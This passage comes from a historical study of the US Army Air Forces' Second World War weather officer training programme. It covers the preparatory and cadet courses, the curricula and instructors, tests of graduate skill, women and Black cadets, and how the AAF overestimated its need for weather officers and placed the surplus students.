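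Everyone involved agreed to the six-month B course. Rossby thought it would supply enough men without the year-long C course Gordon Chalmers had suggested. The AAF's personnel staff objected that a year was too expensive and would damage the students' morale.

Zimmerman pointed to the Navy's recruiting and to the draft, which was driving likely students out of college. He also cited an incomplete analysis of the Army's enlisted reserve, which suggested that fewer than 1 per cent of its members would qualify for the B course. The personnel staff gave way on the understanding that the AAF would use the C course only when the other two courses could not supply enough men.

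Enrolment seems to support Zimmerman. The AAF planned to start 3,000 men on the B course in March 1943, but about 1,600 turned up. It planned for 2,500 in the first C course and got more than 3,500. The comparison is slightly unfair to Rossby, because the AAF sometimes sent men who qualified for the B course to C colleges. Bernat (2007), a former trainee, remembered in *Overview of the Army Meteorology Program and the Program at Reed College* that 33 of them arrived at Reed, in Oregon, in May after waiting three months for a B place. Even so, far more able high-school graduates were clearly available than men with a year of college mathematics.

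### What the preparatory courses taught

Twelve colleges began the C course on 15 February 1943, among them Amherst, Carleton, Haverford, Kenyon, Pomona and Reed. A month later, four larger universities joined them and six institutions started the B course. Most took between 200 and 350 students. The students were privates and would become aviation cadets only when they entered the A course.

W. L. Hart's subcommittee of the UMC drew up the final curricula. It included two other mathematicians, a physicist, a geographer, an English teacher from Harvard and, for history, the writer Bernard De Voto. The weekly hours in class were as follows:

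| Subject | B course | C course |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7 | 6 |
| Mechanics and vector analysis | 7 | 5 |
| Physics | none | 6 |
| Geography | 3 | 3 |
| English, with history in the C course | 3 | 7 |

The B course lasted 26 weeks, with about 22 for teaching and study. The C course lasted 48 weeks, and its second half was at the level of the B course. Over the C course, a student who had arrived with algebra and plane geometry went through trigonometry, analytic geometry and calculus to differential equations. He also learned vector calculus, including the divergence theorem and Stokes's theorem, which relate what happens inside a region to what happens at its edge. Meteorologists use these theorems to describe air flowing into, out of and around a region, and the A course relied on them to teach the physics of moving air.

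The physics classes concentrated on principles that mattered for weather, and geography covered climates and landforms around the world. Brigadier General Howard of the Army's Technical Training Command opposed including any humanities in the curriculum. The committee kept them, perhaps because weather officers had to explain their forecasts to pilots. It would also have been hard to find a college willing to leave them out.

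Students worked six days a week, with about eight hours of academic work and an hour and a half of drill and exercise each day. Lectures took up a quarter of the academic time, and recitations and quizzes another quarter. Most of the rest was study, usually supervised. Bernat recalled that at Reed the day ran from seven in the morning until ten at night, with breaks for meals and military training.

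The UMC told the colleges they need not follow the outlines exactly, but it set the same examinations for all of them. Each C student took a UMC examination in every subject once a term, in addition to his own college's tests. Comparing scores across the colleges gave the UMC a better check on the teaching than its occasional visits did. The colleges reported failing students to the local Army commander, who nearly always accepted their recommendations.

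### Did preparation work as well as selection?

The strongest evidence for the two courses is the ability of the people they attracted. At six typical institutions the B students averaged 132 on the Army General Classification Test, which the Army used to sort recruits, and the C students averaged 128. The Army had scaled the test to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so the typical C student was in roughly the top tenth. So high-school graduates who volunteered for a hard scientific course were nearly as able as men who had been to college, and mostly lacked teaching.

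However, the scores measure the students before the courses had taught them much. At Reed, 67 of 268 students (25 per cent) failed the quarterly examinations, two or three times the failure rate in the A course. Bernat attributed the failures to the pace, and to measles and mumps, which kept some students in hospital until they could not catch up. He was wrong about parts of the wider programme (he thought that Chicago taught the only A course), but he kept a list of every student at Reed and organised their reunions, so his count is probably reliable. The examinations were evidently used to select students as well as to check the teaching.

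The AAF never properly compared the B and C students with other cadets in the A course and later in weather stations, because it cut the requirement in 1943, sent only part of one B class on to the A course, and closed both preparatory courses before it could judge their graduates at work. The closest comparison is Major General Olds's course at Utah, which took men with much less mathematics and did not first teach them what they had missed. That course may also have been worse in other ways, but its graduates' poor test results make Zimmerman's refusal to lower the standard look sensible.

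A man who began the preparatory C course in February 1943 could not become a weather officer before the autumn of 1944. The AAF was therefore recruiting eighteen-year-olds to meet a need it had to estimate more than a year and a half ahead, and an error in that estimate would harm them more than the men already in the A course. The colleges had less reason to worry about the estimate. Reed was in desperate financial trouble when the soldiers arrived, and Bernat credits the Army's money with helping it survive.

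### Women

About 100 of some 6,000 American officers trained in meteorology during the war were women, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *A change of climate*. The 6,000 appears to be the Army Air Forces' total, but most of the women, like those at MIT, probably came through the Navy. One of them, Marguerite Hunold of the WAVES, the Navy's women's reserve, became the first woman to work in Alaska as a naval weather officer, according to The National WWII Museum's *Marguerite Hunold and Weather Forecasting in the Aleutians*.

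Women also entered as civilians, particularly as teachers. Joanne Gerould, later Joanne Simpson, was studying astrophysics at Chicago and took a meteorology course for her pilot's licence. When she asked Rossby for more, he signed her up within ten minutes to train as a teacher for the wartime courses, by her account in NASA Earth Observatory's *Joanne Simpson*. Six other women joined her, and she taught aviation cadets, many of them older than she was, until the war ended.

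The Weather Bureau required the same qualifications of women as of men. In a 1942 notice, reprinted in Senesac's *On the Front Lines of Change*, the Bureau admitted that there had been "much prejudice" against employing women as meteorologists and encouraged them to apply because trained men were so scarce. The Bureau had two women on its observing and forecasting staff at the time of Pearl Harbor. By 1945 it employed more than 900 women in all, mainly as clerks and junior observers.

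### Black cadets

The AAF began looking for a Black weather officer because it was forming a segregated fighter squadron at Tuskegee. White notes that the AAF could not borrow one from the Weather Bureau, which had no Black professional staff. At the AAF's request, MIT officials searched widely before choosing Wallace Reed for the class of July 1941. According to MIT Black History's *Wallace P. Reed and the Tuskegee weather detachment, ca. 1944*, fourteen more Black cadets and one enlisted forecaster followed him.

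Some of these men came to meteorology because they could not train as military pilots. Charles Anderson, a chemistry graduate, had poor eyesight and thought the weather service wanted his mathematics and chemistry. Archie Williams was already teaching student pilots at Tuskegee as a civilian, but at almost 27 he was too old for the Army's flight training. The weather course had raised its age limit to 30 the year before, and he took it at UCLA.

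In February 1943 AAF headquarters confirmed that it still required only seven Black weather officers, although twice that number had qualified or were in training. White found no explanation for the difference.

With so few places for Black cadets, the AAF could be highly selective. White gives the education of ten of the Black weather officers, at least eight of whom had degrees, including a master's in mathematics. Many white cadets also had degrees, so this does not prove that the AAF set a higher standard for Black applicants. But the AAF was turning away qualified Black men in the same months that it was recruiting high-school graduates for the C course and complaining that it could not find enough people.

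## What did a cadet learn in 33 weeks, who taught it, and how good were the graduates?

The A course grew out of the graduate programme that Rossby had started at MIT. Edward Lorenz left a mathematics doctorate at Harvard to join the MIT class of March 1942. In an interview published as *Edward Lorenz Revisiting the Limits of Predictability and Their Implications* (Reeves 2014), he remembered the training as the regular graduate course "crowded into a shorter period". His class had nine months. From January 1943 cadets had 33 weeks, split into three eleven-week terms with a week's break between terms. Rossby had accepted this length when the Directorate of Weather wanted a seven-month course.

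### Six days a week

According to Walters, cadets at the universities had about six hours of class and four hours of supervised study hall a day, six days a week. Over the 33 weeks, that makes 1,188 hours of class and almost 800 of study. They had about two hours of laboratory or field work for each hour of lectures. They took an exam on all their subjects every week and a final at the end of each course.

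Cadets had to fit military training around their coursework, drilling before the term began, in their free time, and sometimes during recess weeks. Late in 1943 the AAF began sending them to Florida for basic training before they reached the universities, which left them free to concentrate on meteorology. The Army's own school had a longer class day, with seven hours of classes followed by an hour and a half of military and physical training and two and a quarter hours of compulsory study.

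Cadets spent most of their time on weather maps. At Chicago in 1940, the meteorological laboratory met for 16 hours a week in all three terms, while lecture courses such as descriptive meteorology and the physics of the high atmosphere met for four hours a week for one term. John Borchert, who finished at MIT late in 1942, recalled in his memoir *The War Years* that map laboratories and briefing sessions filled every afternoon. He did best in these and in Hurd Willett's lectures, and he "didn't care much for the theoretical parts".

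Early in 1944 the AAF's Training Command wrote down the subjects of the A course and their hours. These were the main ones:

| Subject | Class hours |
|---|---|
| Surface weather charts and forecasting | 511 |
| Auxiliary charts and diagrams | 176 |
| Air mass analysis | 112 |
| The weather observer's work | 108 |
| Dynamic meteorology | 99 |
| Single-station analysis | 90 |
| World geography and climatology | 75 |
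| Synoptic meteorology | 66 |
| Running a weather station | 24 |

Short courses on observing from aircraft, operating radiosondes, predicting sea swell and forecasting more than 48 hours ahead filled the remaining time. The hours in the table exceed the 1,188 available at the universities, so the table probably describes the Army school, which had nearly 1,400 hours because it taught seven hours a day. The universities presumably divided their time similarly, since they followed the same curriculum.

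In the surface-chart laboratory, a cadet decoded incoming reports, plotted them on a map, analysed the map and wrote a forecast from it, day after day. Some exercises used past weather from the theatres of war, and others required a detailed forecast along the route of a planned flight. The auxiliary charts showed the air above the ground, either in vertical slices or at a fixed height. According to MIT News, Rossby designed the wartime curriculum and had done much to bring this vertical dimension into forecasting.

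Single-station analysis was the exercise most obviously shaped by the war. The cadet received the surface, balloon and radiosonde observations from one station and had to map the weather over a much wider region, at the ground and at three kilometres up, then make a forecast from that map. A forecaster on a remote island, or one whose weather came from enemy territory, might have little else to work with.

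Chicago's first timetable included the physics of the high atmosphere as a separate subject, but the 1944 list did not. Oceanography, which visiting lecturers at Chicago had taught as a branch of physics, had by 1944 become a course on forecasting swell. Cadets now spent 108 hours learning the work of the enlisted observers they would supervise, including how to repair instruments and send reports by teletype.

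*Weathering Heights*, a 2010 dissertation on the history of aeronautical meteorology, argues that the interests of aviation produced a science centred on pilots, at the expense of fields such as agricultural climatology. The curriculum fits that argument, since nearly everything in it served an air force, as would be expected of a course the AAF paid for because it needed forecasters for its aircraft.

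### Maps and equations

The course combined synoptic and dynamic meteorology. In synoptic meteorology, forecasters plot observations that many stations make at the same moment on one map. This includes forecasting from air masses and fronts. In dynamic meteorology, they use the laws of motion and heat to work out how air must behave.

A standard result of dynamic meteorology gives the wind at flying height. Air tends to move from high pressure towards low, but the Earth's rotation deflects it, to the right in the northern hemisphere. Above the friction of the ground, the two effects nearly balance, and the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure instead of across them. Its speed is then

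V = Δp / (ρ f d)

where Δp is the difference in pressure between two lines on the map, d is the distance between them, ρ is the density of the air, and f measures the deflecting effect of the Earth's rotation, which increases with latitude. At 45 degrees, f is about 0.0001 per second. If the pressure changes by 4 millibars (400 pascals) over 300 kilometres and the air has a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, the wind is 400 / (1.2 × 0.0001 × 300,000), or about 11 metres per second. If the lines are only half as far apart, the wind is twice as strong.

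A forecaster could therefore use the spacing of the lines on his map to estimate the wind where nobody had measured it. This mattered to navigators because an aircraft flying for two hours across a wind of 11 metres per second drifts about 80 kilometres off course if the navigator does not correct for it.

Another example is stability, which the Training Command's list names as part of the dynamics course. Dry air cools by about 10°C for every kilometre it rises. Suppose a radiosonde shows that the air one kilometre up is 12°C colder than the air at the ground. Air rising from the ground will be 2°C warmer than its surroundings at that height, and therefore lighter, so it will keep rising. This can produce showers and thunderstorms. If the air a kilometre up is only 6°C colder, the rising air will be 4°C colder than its surroundings and will sink back. The cadets plotted soundings on energy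 diagrams to make this comparison at every height, including for moist air, which cools more slowly once its water vapour starts to condense.

University of Chicago Magazine credits Rossby with leading meteorology's change from a descriptive science to a predictive one based on physics and mathematical models. Turner (2005), in *Aviation, World War II, and the reformation of American meteorological culture*, argues that the wartime course spread this physical understanding to a whole generation of meteorologists. That claim seems too strong, because the Army school's course gave dynamic meteorology 99 hours, about 7 per cent of the total, and gave almost 900 to the four subjects devoted to analysing charts and soundings.

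Cadets used the physics from their dynamics lectures in the laboratory, when they drew winds or judged stability. They had needed calculus to get in. A graduate like Borchert probably left with a good practical understanding of why the methods worked, though he would have needed further study to do research.

### One region or the whole world?

Rossby wanted each university to specialise in the weather of one region, within an overall plan that balanced their efforts. Chicago had emphasised the tropics from the start. Late in 1942 there were also complaints from the field that few officers could analyse tropical weather. In the summer of 1943, the AAF's training staff told the universities to spend as much as half of the synoptic laboratory time on the weather of a particular area.

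The order was difficult to carry out because the AAF did not know in advance where it would send each cadet. Much of the weather information about the war zones was also secret, though intelligence officers agreed to release it if it was not too detailed. The universities concentrated on particular regions anyway, until weather officers got the policy reversed that October.

Rossby had a point that 33 weeks was too short to learn the weather of the whole world. The weather officers replied that they needed men with basic knowledge that applied anywhere, and that the AAF could teach the details of a region later, in the theatre or at a special school. Their argument was stronger because postings were so unpredictable. Borchert spent five months at an airfield in Alabama before going to England. Chicago opened an Institute of Tropical Meteorology in Puerto Rico in the same month as the reversal,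 so the AAF had somewhere to send officers who needed tropical training.

Cadets with chemistry degrees were an exception. In the summer of 1943 the Chemical Warfare Service asked for about 125 officers trained in meteorology, because weather strongly affects how well chemical weapons work. The schools chose cadets with suitable degrees and excused them from some classes. At MIT they studied turbulence near the ground instead of long-range forecasting, and at Grand Rapids they skipped single-station analysis. These cadets could specialise because the AAF knew what job it wanted them for.

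### Making teachers out of students

In 1940 the regular university staff could teach all the cadets, with help from a few promising recent graduates in the laboratories. The large classes of 1943 needed far more teachers. Most of the new ones were civilians from the Weather Bureau, and others were weather officers who had taken the course themselves. The universities also began keeping a few of the top cadets from each class to help teach the next one. MIT kept five out of about a hundred, including Lorenz, who taught the next two classes.

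New York University considered one instructor for every 20 students a desirable ratio. At that ratio, a class of 100 has five teachers, and keeping five of its graduates as instructors doubles the staff. The next class can then have 200 students at the same ratio, and the field loses only 5 per cent of the new forecasters. If the staff doubled this way after every class, a programme that started with 116 cadets could take 1,856 in its fifth class. The universities' fifth class, in January 1943, had about 1,750.

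The match is partly a coincidence, because the classes overlapped. The 400 cadets who had started in September 1942 were still studying in January, so the universities could keep graduates only from the first three classes. Those classes had at most about 730 graduates, and one in 20 of those is 37. At New York's ratio, the 2,150 cadets then at the universities needed about 107 teachers. Even if every graduate kept since 1940 was still teaching, the universities had to find more than half their teachers elsewhere. Lorenz's memory of MIT is consistent with this, since he thought nearly 400 students followed his class of about a hundred.

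Grand Rapids was hiring from the same small pool at the same time. The universities managed partly by holding very large lectures, some with more than 350 students at New York and Chicago. At Chicago, a professor with one or two assistants typically lectured to 160 or more cadets. The cadets then did laboratory work in groups of 30 to 50, with two or three instructors, and practised taking observations in groups of six.

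The overall ratio at New York improved a great deal during the programme:

| Date | Students per instructor |
|---|---|
| At the outset | about 20 |
| July 1943 | 14 |
| October 1943 | 11 |
| March 1944 | 6 |
| May 1944 | 8 |

However, the ratio of staff to cadets was best when the programme was nearly over. The AAF had stopped adding new classes, so the number of cadets fell while the trained staff remained. The January 1943 class, the largest, probably had the most cadets per instructor.

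Officers in the field complained that the universities were keeping the "cream" of each class as instructors. The universities admitted it and replied that cadets deserved to learn from the ablest young men in the service. The universities were clearly right during the expansion, because an officer who taught 20 cadets added 20 forecasters within eight months, while one sent to an air base added only himself. This argument no longer held once the AAF had enough forecasters, but by then it was also starting fewer classes.

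The instructors were supposed to be the best in the service, but the AAF promoted them more slowly than officers in the field, and they complained. The Weather Wing changed its policy late in 1943. More seriously, many instructors had never worked as forecasters. In March 1943 the UMC proposed giving each university two extra officers, so that two of its instructors could always be away on a two-month tour at a weather station. The AAF could not spare the men. Later it sent instructors to the field for short periods, usually between terms, but it rarely brought experienced forecasters back to teach.

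### Learning to run a weather station

Early in 1943 Colonel H. H. Bassett, the acting Director of Weather, collected criticisms of the university-trained officers from inspections and field reports. According to these criticisms, too few officers could analyse upper-air winds or the problems of the tropics, and many did not understand the observer's work. Officers gave too much weight to one part of the evidence and neglected the rest, and they could not explain a forecast aloud so that a pilot would understand it. Too many could not fill in the official forms. Bassett also passed on complaints that they lacked "scientific curiosity and professional pride".

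These complaints cannot show how common the faults were, because inspectors wrote down problems and nobody counted the officers who did well. The critics were also describing graduates of the first three classes at most, before the 33-week course and the very large class of January 1943. But the complaints about practical work are believable because everyone involved agreed about the cause. The universities taught meteorology, but a forecaster in charge of a station also had to run an office.

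Colonel McNeal, the director of training at Grand Rapids, suggested teaching station work to graduates in one place, such as his own school, because the universities had neither the instruments nor the staff for it. Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Chavasse, at AAF headquarters, said that the need for officers was too great to allow even a week's internship. He wanted to rely on the model weather stations that the Directorate of Weather had planned for the universities.

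Lieutenant Colonel W. O. Senter had already objected to the idea, arguing that a standard station needed 100 men and teletype machines that were in short supply. His colleague W. H. Neal replied that the cadets could do most of the work themselves, supervised by the weather officers already on the teaching staff and helped by one enlisted observer. To get around the shortage and the need for secrecy, the directorate planned to run teletype tapes at least a week old through a dummy transmitter.

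When the stations at last opened in the summer and autumn of 1943, each had at least 1,000 square feet, divided into a display room, an analysis room and an office. The New York station ran three six-hour shifts a day. Half of each shift acted as forecasters and half as observers, and at the end the weather officer on duty led a discussion of the day's work. At UCLA, each cadet spent four days in the station, starting as an observer and finishing as a forecaster.

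This was useful but brief. A New York cadet did three shifts, or 18 hours, about 1.5 per cent of his class time. Grand Rapids considered model stations impractical for teaching station procedure and relied on the 108 hours of observer training. It already had the equipment for this because it also trained enlisted observers.

The UMC proposed a fourth term of practical work, which the AAF refused in June 1943. There was a good case for the extra term. The head of the Army detachment at UCLA reported that an officer in charge of a station spent about half his time on administration, but cadets at UCLA and Caltech learned only a little of this work, in their free time. The training staff replied that officers should make up the gaps at domestic weather stations before going overseas.

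Borchert's experience shows how well that could work. After his five months in Alabama, he served under more experienced officers at two bomber bases in England before taking charge of a new station at Wendling in September 1943. He found the bomber crews' accounts of the weather after each mission "a priceless teaching experience". But he had graduated when forecasters were scarce and joined stations where other weather officers could teach him. Officers sent straight to isolated posts had to learn without that help.

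### The forecasting test of 1944

In the spring of 1944 the AAF compared forecasts made at the schools with those of working forecasters. The weather service regularly tested its forecasters in the continental United States on short-range forecasting, and that February the training staff ordered the six schools teaching the A course to give the same test to all their students and instructors. Between early April and early June, everyone made at least three forecasts a week, each covering pressure, temperature, cloud-base height, visibility, and the rain or snow in each six-hour period.

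Three of the six schools did better than the average field station, and the Army school at Chanute Field did best. Walters treats this as objective evidence that the course was good. It is the best evidence there is, because it measures forecasts rather than opinions, but it has several weaknesses.

New York and MIT did not have enough forms to test everyone. The schools tested instructors as well as cadets, which probably raised their scores. Part of the difference between schools may come from location, because weather is not equally hard to forecast in Los Angeles and Massachusetts.

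The field average was also a low standard because it included enlisted forecasters. For about two years, the Technical Training Command had required its schools to pass 85 per cent of each enlisted class, where about half had passed before. Three of six schools above the average is what one would expect if the schools and the field were equally good.

Most of the cadets taking the test had started in October 1943 and were in their last term. They had more teachers per student than any earlier class and had access to model stations, so their results are weak evidence about the far larger number of cadets who graduated in 1943. The test covered only short-range forecasts inside the United States, so it left out the tropical work that the field had criticised and the job of explaining a forecast to a crew.

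Given these limits, a cadet near the end of the course could probably forecast tomorrow's weather about as well as the average forecaster on duty at home, a good result for someone who had started meteorology less than a year earlier. Chanute's success suggests that the course did not depend on famous professors, though its cadets may also have gained from more time in class.

### Retraining forecasters in the field

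Other tests in 1944 gave much worse results. At Chanute, the weather service ran a "proficiency course" that was really two weeks of examinations. By far the longest part was 62 hours of analysing charts and making forecasts. Only 17 of the 68 officers who took the course passed, and more than 80 of about 100 enlisted men failed.

These figures cannot measure the A course, because the men were not a random sample. The weather service started the scheme to test the graduates of Major General Olds's course in Utah. It then invited regional commanders to send other forecasters, including some whose work seemed inadequate. Many believed they were coming for a refresher course and left their lecture notes behind. Two recent Chanute graduates took the examinations with each class as a check. They thought the tests were fair for their purpose but too hard for men who had not forecast for as long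 as five years.

The AAF also retrained competent forecasters, many of whom had been at isolated stations overseas for 18 months or more and had lost touch with new methods. In December 1943, Rossby proposed an advanced course at Chicago. The AAF thought it excellent for second-year graduate students but far too academic for the weather service in wartime, so it set up its own Advanced and Refresher Course at Chanute. The Chanute course started in May 1944 with 32 officers and enlisted men and lasted nine weeks, later eleven.

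Few of the first students liked the course. Several said it was too elementary and buried the new developments they had come to learn among theory repeated from the A course. They also complained that the instructors, who had taken the A course, had no field experience. The school replied that some of its critics had come mainly for a few months at home. Both sides may have been right, but in June 1945 a conference on weather training recommended using officers with overseas experience as instructors wherever possible, and AAF headquarters agreed. Using new graduates as teachers had given the universities enough staff for beginners, but it did not suit students who had more practical experience than their instructors.

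The Weather Wing also tried to teach forecasters what the classroom had left out. Many had never flown through the weather they predicted. From early 1944 the Wing encouraged them to write a forecast 24 hours ahead for a particular flight, go on the flight, and sketch the actual clouds on the way. Most who took part flew once every one to three months. That July the Wing also sent seven teams around the domestic stations for three days at each. A team typically included an eminent civilian meteorologist, a specialist in briefing aircrews and an experienced instructor.

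Graduates might have needed this retraining even if the A course had succeeded, because the science was changing quickly and skills fade without use. But the visiting teams and the flights addressed the same weaknesses that Bassett had listed in 1943, especially in talking to pilots, so the AAF evidently thought those weaknesses remained.

### What no course could have taught

Some critics blamed the training for the limits of the science, most clearly in tropical meteorology. The Bergen methods came from the middle latitudes, where contrasting air masses meet along fronts, and meteorologists knew much less about the tropics. Lewis, Fearon and Klieforth write in *Herbert Riehl* that even after the war the field had few observations and its dynamics were poorly understood. Riehl, later known as the "father of tropical meteorology", came into the subject through the war. More hours on the tropics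 in 1942 would have given cadets more practice, but there was little reliable theory to teach them.

How much the new methods could improve anyone's forecasts is also uncertain. One of the Weather Bureau's air-mass analysts told Time around 1940 that the methods had raised the accuracy of official forecasts from about 85 per cent to 90. If so, they had cut errors by a third, a large gain for an airline or a bomber group, though one forecast in ten would still be wrong. The estimate is only a rough guide, because the analyst worked with the new methods and did not explain how the Bureau scored forecasts.

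Long-range forecasting caused the most serious scientific dispute among the people running the programme. Irving Krick, who directed the A course at Caltech, believed he had found a way to forecast weeks ahead. In a 1938 article for Caltech's magazine, he wrote that his method relied on the positions of the great air streams that govern long-term weather trends, which he said were predictable for a month or more. He also sold long-range forecasts privately.

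Turner describes Krick as the only real threat to the Bergen group's leadership of American meteorology, because he had powerful friends at Caltech and in the AAF. The group set out to isolate and discredit him, and succeeded. In Turner's account, that campaign made meteorologists suspicious of long-range forecasting and weather modification for many years.

The group had far more influence than Krick over university posts and training, so its success does not show that he was wrong. The wartime curriculum included his subject, long-range forecasting, but the Training Command listed it as a "critical survey" of methods for forecasting beyond 48 hours. MIT cut it to make room for chemical warfare.

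Lorenz found stronger evidence against forecasting far ahead years after he had taught the cadets. Around 1960 he was running a simple weather-like model with twelve variables on an early desk-sized computer. To look again at the results of an earlier run, he restarted it partway through with the numbers on his printout. The new run soon diverged from the old one and ended up completely different, because the printout had rounded the numbers and the model had magnified the tiny differences.

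If the real atmosphere behaves this way, small errors in the observations, which no network can avoid, will eventually ruin any forecast. Some meteorologists objected that the model was too simple, and one told Lorenz that his method of calculation had caused the effect. But Jule Charney, one of the most influential meteorologists of the time, accepted the result. An international research programme that had aimed to produce two-week forecasts changed its goal to finding out whether such forecasts were possible.

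In 2007 Lorenz told Reeves that the limit for day-to-day forecasts seemed to be around two weeks, and that he had little hope for forecasts a month ahead. This does not rule out everything Krick claimed, because a trend averaged over a month may be predictable even when the weather on a particular day is not. But better teaching could not have enabled a forecaster in 1943 to tell a commander what the weather over a target would be on a given day a month later.

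## Why were too many weather officers trained, and what happened to the surplus?

In May 1943, while it was still working out how to improve the A course, the AAF found that it had planned for more than twice as many weather officers as it needed. The UMC had stopped taking applications two months earlier, but nearly 8,000 students were still in the three courses, and closing the programme took another eighteen months.

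### From 1,000 officers to 10,000

Immediately after Pearl Harbor, according to Walters, AAF officials assumed they would need a large number of weather officers, but they did not try to estimate how many. Their first figure, in February 1942, was 1,000, and by the end of the year they had raised it to 10,000.

| Date of estimate | Weather officers needed |
|---|---|
| February 1942 | 1,000 |
| September 1942 | 4,000 |
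| Late 1942 | 1,350 by June 1943, 3,500 by September 1943, 5,000 by January 1944 and 10,000 by January 1945 |
| May 1943 | 4,500, enough until the end of 1944 |

*The AAF Weather Service* links the jump to 10,000 with the plan for an air force of 273 combat groups, which became firm late in 1942. A group was the AAF's main fighting unit, usually made up of three or four squadrons. But the growth of the air force explains only part of the increase. In February the AAF had wanted 1,000 officers for 115 groups, or about nine per group. At that ratio, 273 groups would have needed about 2,400 officers. The new figure allowed about 37 per group.

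Some of the difference came from the assumption that every squadron needed its own weather officer, which experience in the combat zones did not support. But 273 groups had at most about 1,100 squadrons, so one officer for each would account for only about a tenth of the 10,000. The planners must also have allowed too many officers for weather stations and headquarters. Later reports from the field support this, since they showed that the AAF was still authorising well over twice as many weather officers as its units needed after it had removed most of the squadron posts and trimmed the others.

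The people who made the estimate had more to fear from a shortage than a surplus. Brigadier General McClelland and Colonel Zimmerman were responsible for the weather service, and Major General Olds had just used the shortage of forecasters to justify training his own. Brigadier General Howard's warning that the AAF was training too many weather officers was easy to dismiss because he was also complaining about the humanities classes and the committee in Chicago.

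The AAF planned no better for enlisted observers. In mid-1943 the Weather Wing predicted that it would be 3,375 observers short by the end of 1944. The AAF's training staff eventually replied that under new staffing rules it would have 6,518 too many. Walters found no sign that anyone had carefully studied the long-term need for observers while the service was expanding.

### The revision of May 1943

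In early May 1943 AAF headquarters revised a manning table, the official list of the posts each unit could fill. The revision removed the weather officer from nearly all tactical squadrons and cut the number at stations and squadron headquarters. Headquarters estimated that by the end of the year it would need about 800 fewer weather officers than it had expected.

Major General Barney Giles, who was in charge of operations and requirements, went much further, insisting that by the end of 1943 the AAF would have enough weather officers to last through 1944. He put the number at 4,500, including that December's graduates. Giles had not allowed for any expansion in 1945, but according to the official history, his figure was far more accurate than any other the AAF had used since the start of the war.

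When the revision came, the first C students were less than a quarter of the way through their preparatory course, and none could have become a weather officer for more than another year. The AAF had planned to follow them with classes of 5,000 every four months from May 1943, or 15,000 new C students a year. That was one and a half times the total number of weather officers it wanted.

The AAF did not stop at once. The last C class graduated on 28 May 1944 after a 51-week course, including breaks between terms, so it must have started around the beginning of June 1943, several weeks after the revision. That month the UMC met in Pasadena and discussed what to do with surplus students but reached no decision. Meanwhile, recruits meant for the C course were piling up at basic training centres. The training staff had them screened and sent the suitable ones to the Army Specialized Training Program,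 the Army's much larger college scheme.

The training staff still thought the war might require more weather officers within a year or two. It persuaded the officials of the Army scheme that they might then have to teach a course to prepare men for the A course, but the need never arose. In July the staff stopped admitting men to the B and C courses and let the existing classes finish. On 17 September Giles, by then Chief of the Air Staff, approved a recommendation that the A class due to start at the universities on 4 October should be the last.

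### How the AAF created the surplus

About 4,860 cadets had started the A course by the end of June 1943. At the programme's average rate of loss, roughly 4,300 to 4,450 of them would have become weather officers, close to the number Giles thought the AAF needed. The classes of October 1943 at the universities and Chanute Field added another 1,700 to 1,900 officers. According to the official history, the AAF assigned over 1,800 of its 6,200 trained officers to other duties. These last large classes, which the AAF started five months after Giles's estimate, were about as big as the whole surplus.

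The AAF went ahead partly because it felt bound to the students in the B course. At a UMC meeting in late July, Lieutenant Colonel Chavasse said that the AAF "had promised these boys a commission" and should keep its word if it physically could, even if some of them never became weather officers. Recruits could have read firmer or weaker versions of that promise. In December 1942 The Harvard Crimson described graduates of the A course as second lieutenants, but the following February it reported only that they "may receive a commission".

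The training staff looked for other ways to commission the B students. In one of the Technical Training Command's districts, only 10 per cent were both willing to take another kind of cadet training and able to pass the physical examination for it. The personnel staff refused to estimate how many weather officers the AAF would need, which made planning harder. On 21 August the training staff decided that members of the first B class, due to finish on 18 September, could train as aircrew if they wished and qualified. The others would enter the A course.

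A survey in mid-September showed a very large surplus of weather officers, but the training staff kept to its decision because Giles and Rossby insisted on it. About 1,600 men had been taking the B course that spring, so those who went on probably filled most of the places in the October classes. Giles had exposed the error in the requirement, but he was unwilling to make these students suffer for it.

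Men who finished the A course kept their commissions even if the AAF had no weather post for them. The AAF sent about 200 of the men who graduated on 6 September 1943 to train as navigators. Fullmer (2015), a former cadet, recalled that half of his class went to New Jersey for Army intelligence training after being commissioned that November. So not all the men who moved to other work came from the October classes. But if the AAF had cancelled those classes, it would have needed nearly all the earlier graduates as weather officers.

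Walters gives a higher total of 6,924 officers who finished regular weather courses between mid-1939 and Japan's surrender. His figure probably includes later courses, such as the refresher course, for officers who had already qualified. By either total, more than a quarter of the officers ended up in other work.

### Six thousand interviews

The remaining B and C students could no longer expect to enter the A course. In late September 1943 AAF headquarters ordered the Training Command to send a "Meteorological Screening Board" to the colleges. The board split into two groups, and each visited about ten colleges.

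At each college, a board member told the whole class why the programme was closing and what else the men could do. Aircrew training offered a commission, but the board expected most of the men to fail the physical examination, so it stressed communications training for cadets and the enlisted weather observers' course. Other choices included the Army's college scheme, aircraft maintenance, armament, radio and clerical work. Board members then interviewed each student, who ranked his top three choices, and made notes on his academic record, bearing, personality and fitness to be an officer.

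The board had interviewed 6,119 men by early October. Two of its members took the records to the UMC's offices in Chicago and proposed an assignment for each man, based on his choices, the board's rating, his education before the Army and his results in the course. Headquarters insisted on making the final decisions.

The second and last B class graduated on 27 November 1943. Of its 609 members, 358 (59 per cent) became communications cadets. Many of the rest trained as weather observers, and a considerable number went to the Army's college scheme, some against their wishes.

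By the time the C students graduated, headquarters had lost interest and left the Training Command to place them. Most got their first choice, apart from those who wanted the Army's college scheme after it had stopped taking them. The last class had far fewer options than the one before it:

| Assignment | C class of 11 March 1944 | C class of 28 May 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircrew cadet | 266 | 0 |
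| Communications cadet | 227 | 0 |
| Enlisted weather observer | 75 | 216 |
| Enlisted radar training | 0 | 332 |
| Enlisted direction-finding course | 0 | 177 |
| Aircraft mechanic, armourer or radio operator | 38 | 0 |
| Enlisted combat crew | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 606 | 753 |

In the March class, 81 per cent of the men went on to cadet training, which could lead to a commission, but nobody in the May class did. By late March the AAF had filled its quotas for aircrew and communications cadets and would take no more C students. The Training Command wanted to send the May class to basic training centres and from there to gunnery or technical schools. Headquarters refused because it thought the men too able for that, and sent a new board to the colleges to offer them radar and direction finding. The May class, which fared worst, had probably entered the course after the AAF knew that it had too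 many weather officers.

### Rumours and blackboards

The AAF handled the news badly. By September 1943, word of the closure had upset students at New York University and the civilians who met them so much that the Army's local press office asked for an official explanation. The Training Command told the office to announce that other kinds of specialist were acutely needed, which Walters calls "somewhat disingenuous". In early October, the War Department issued a statement about the students' excellent education and attractive opportunities, but it still did not admit that the AAF had overestimated its needs.

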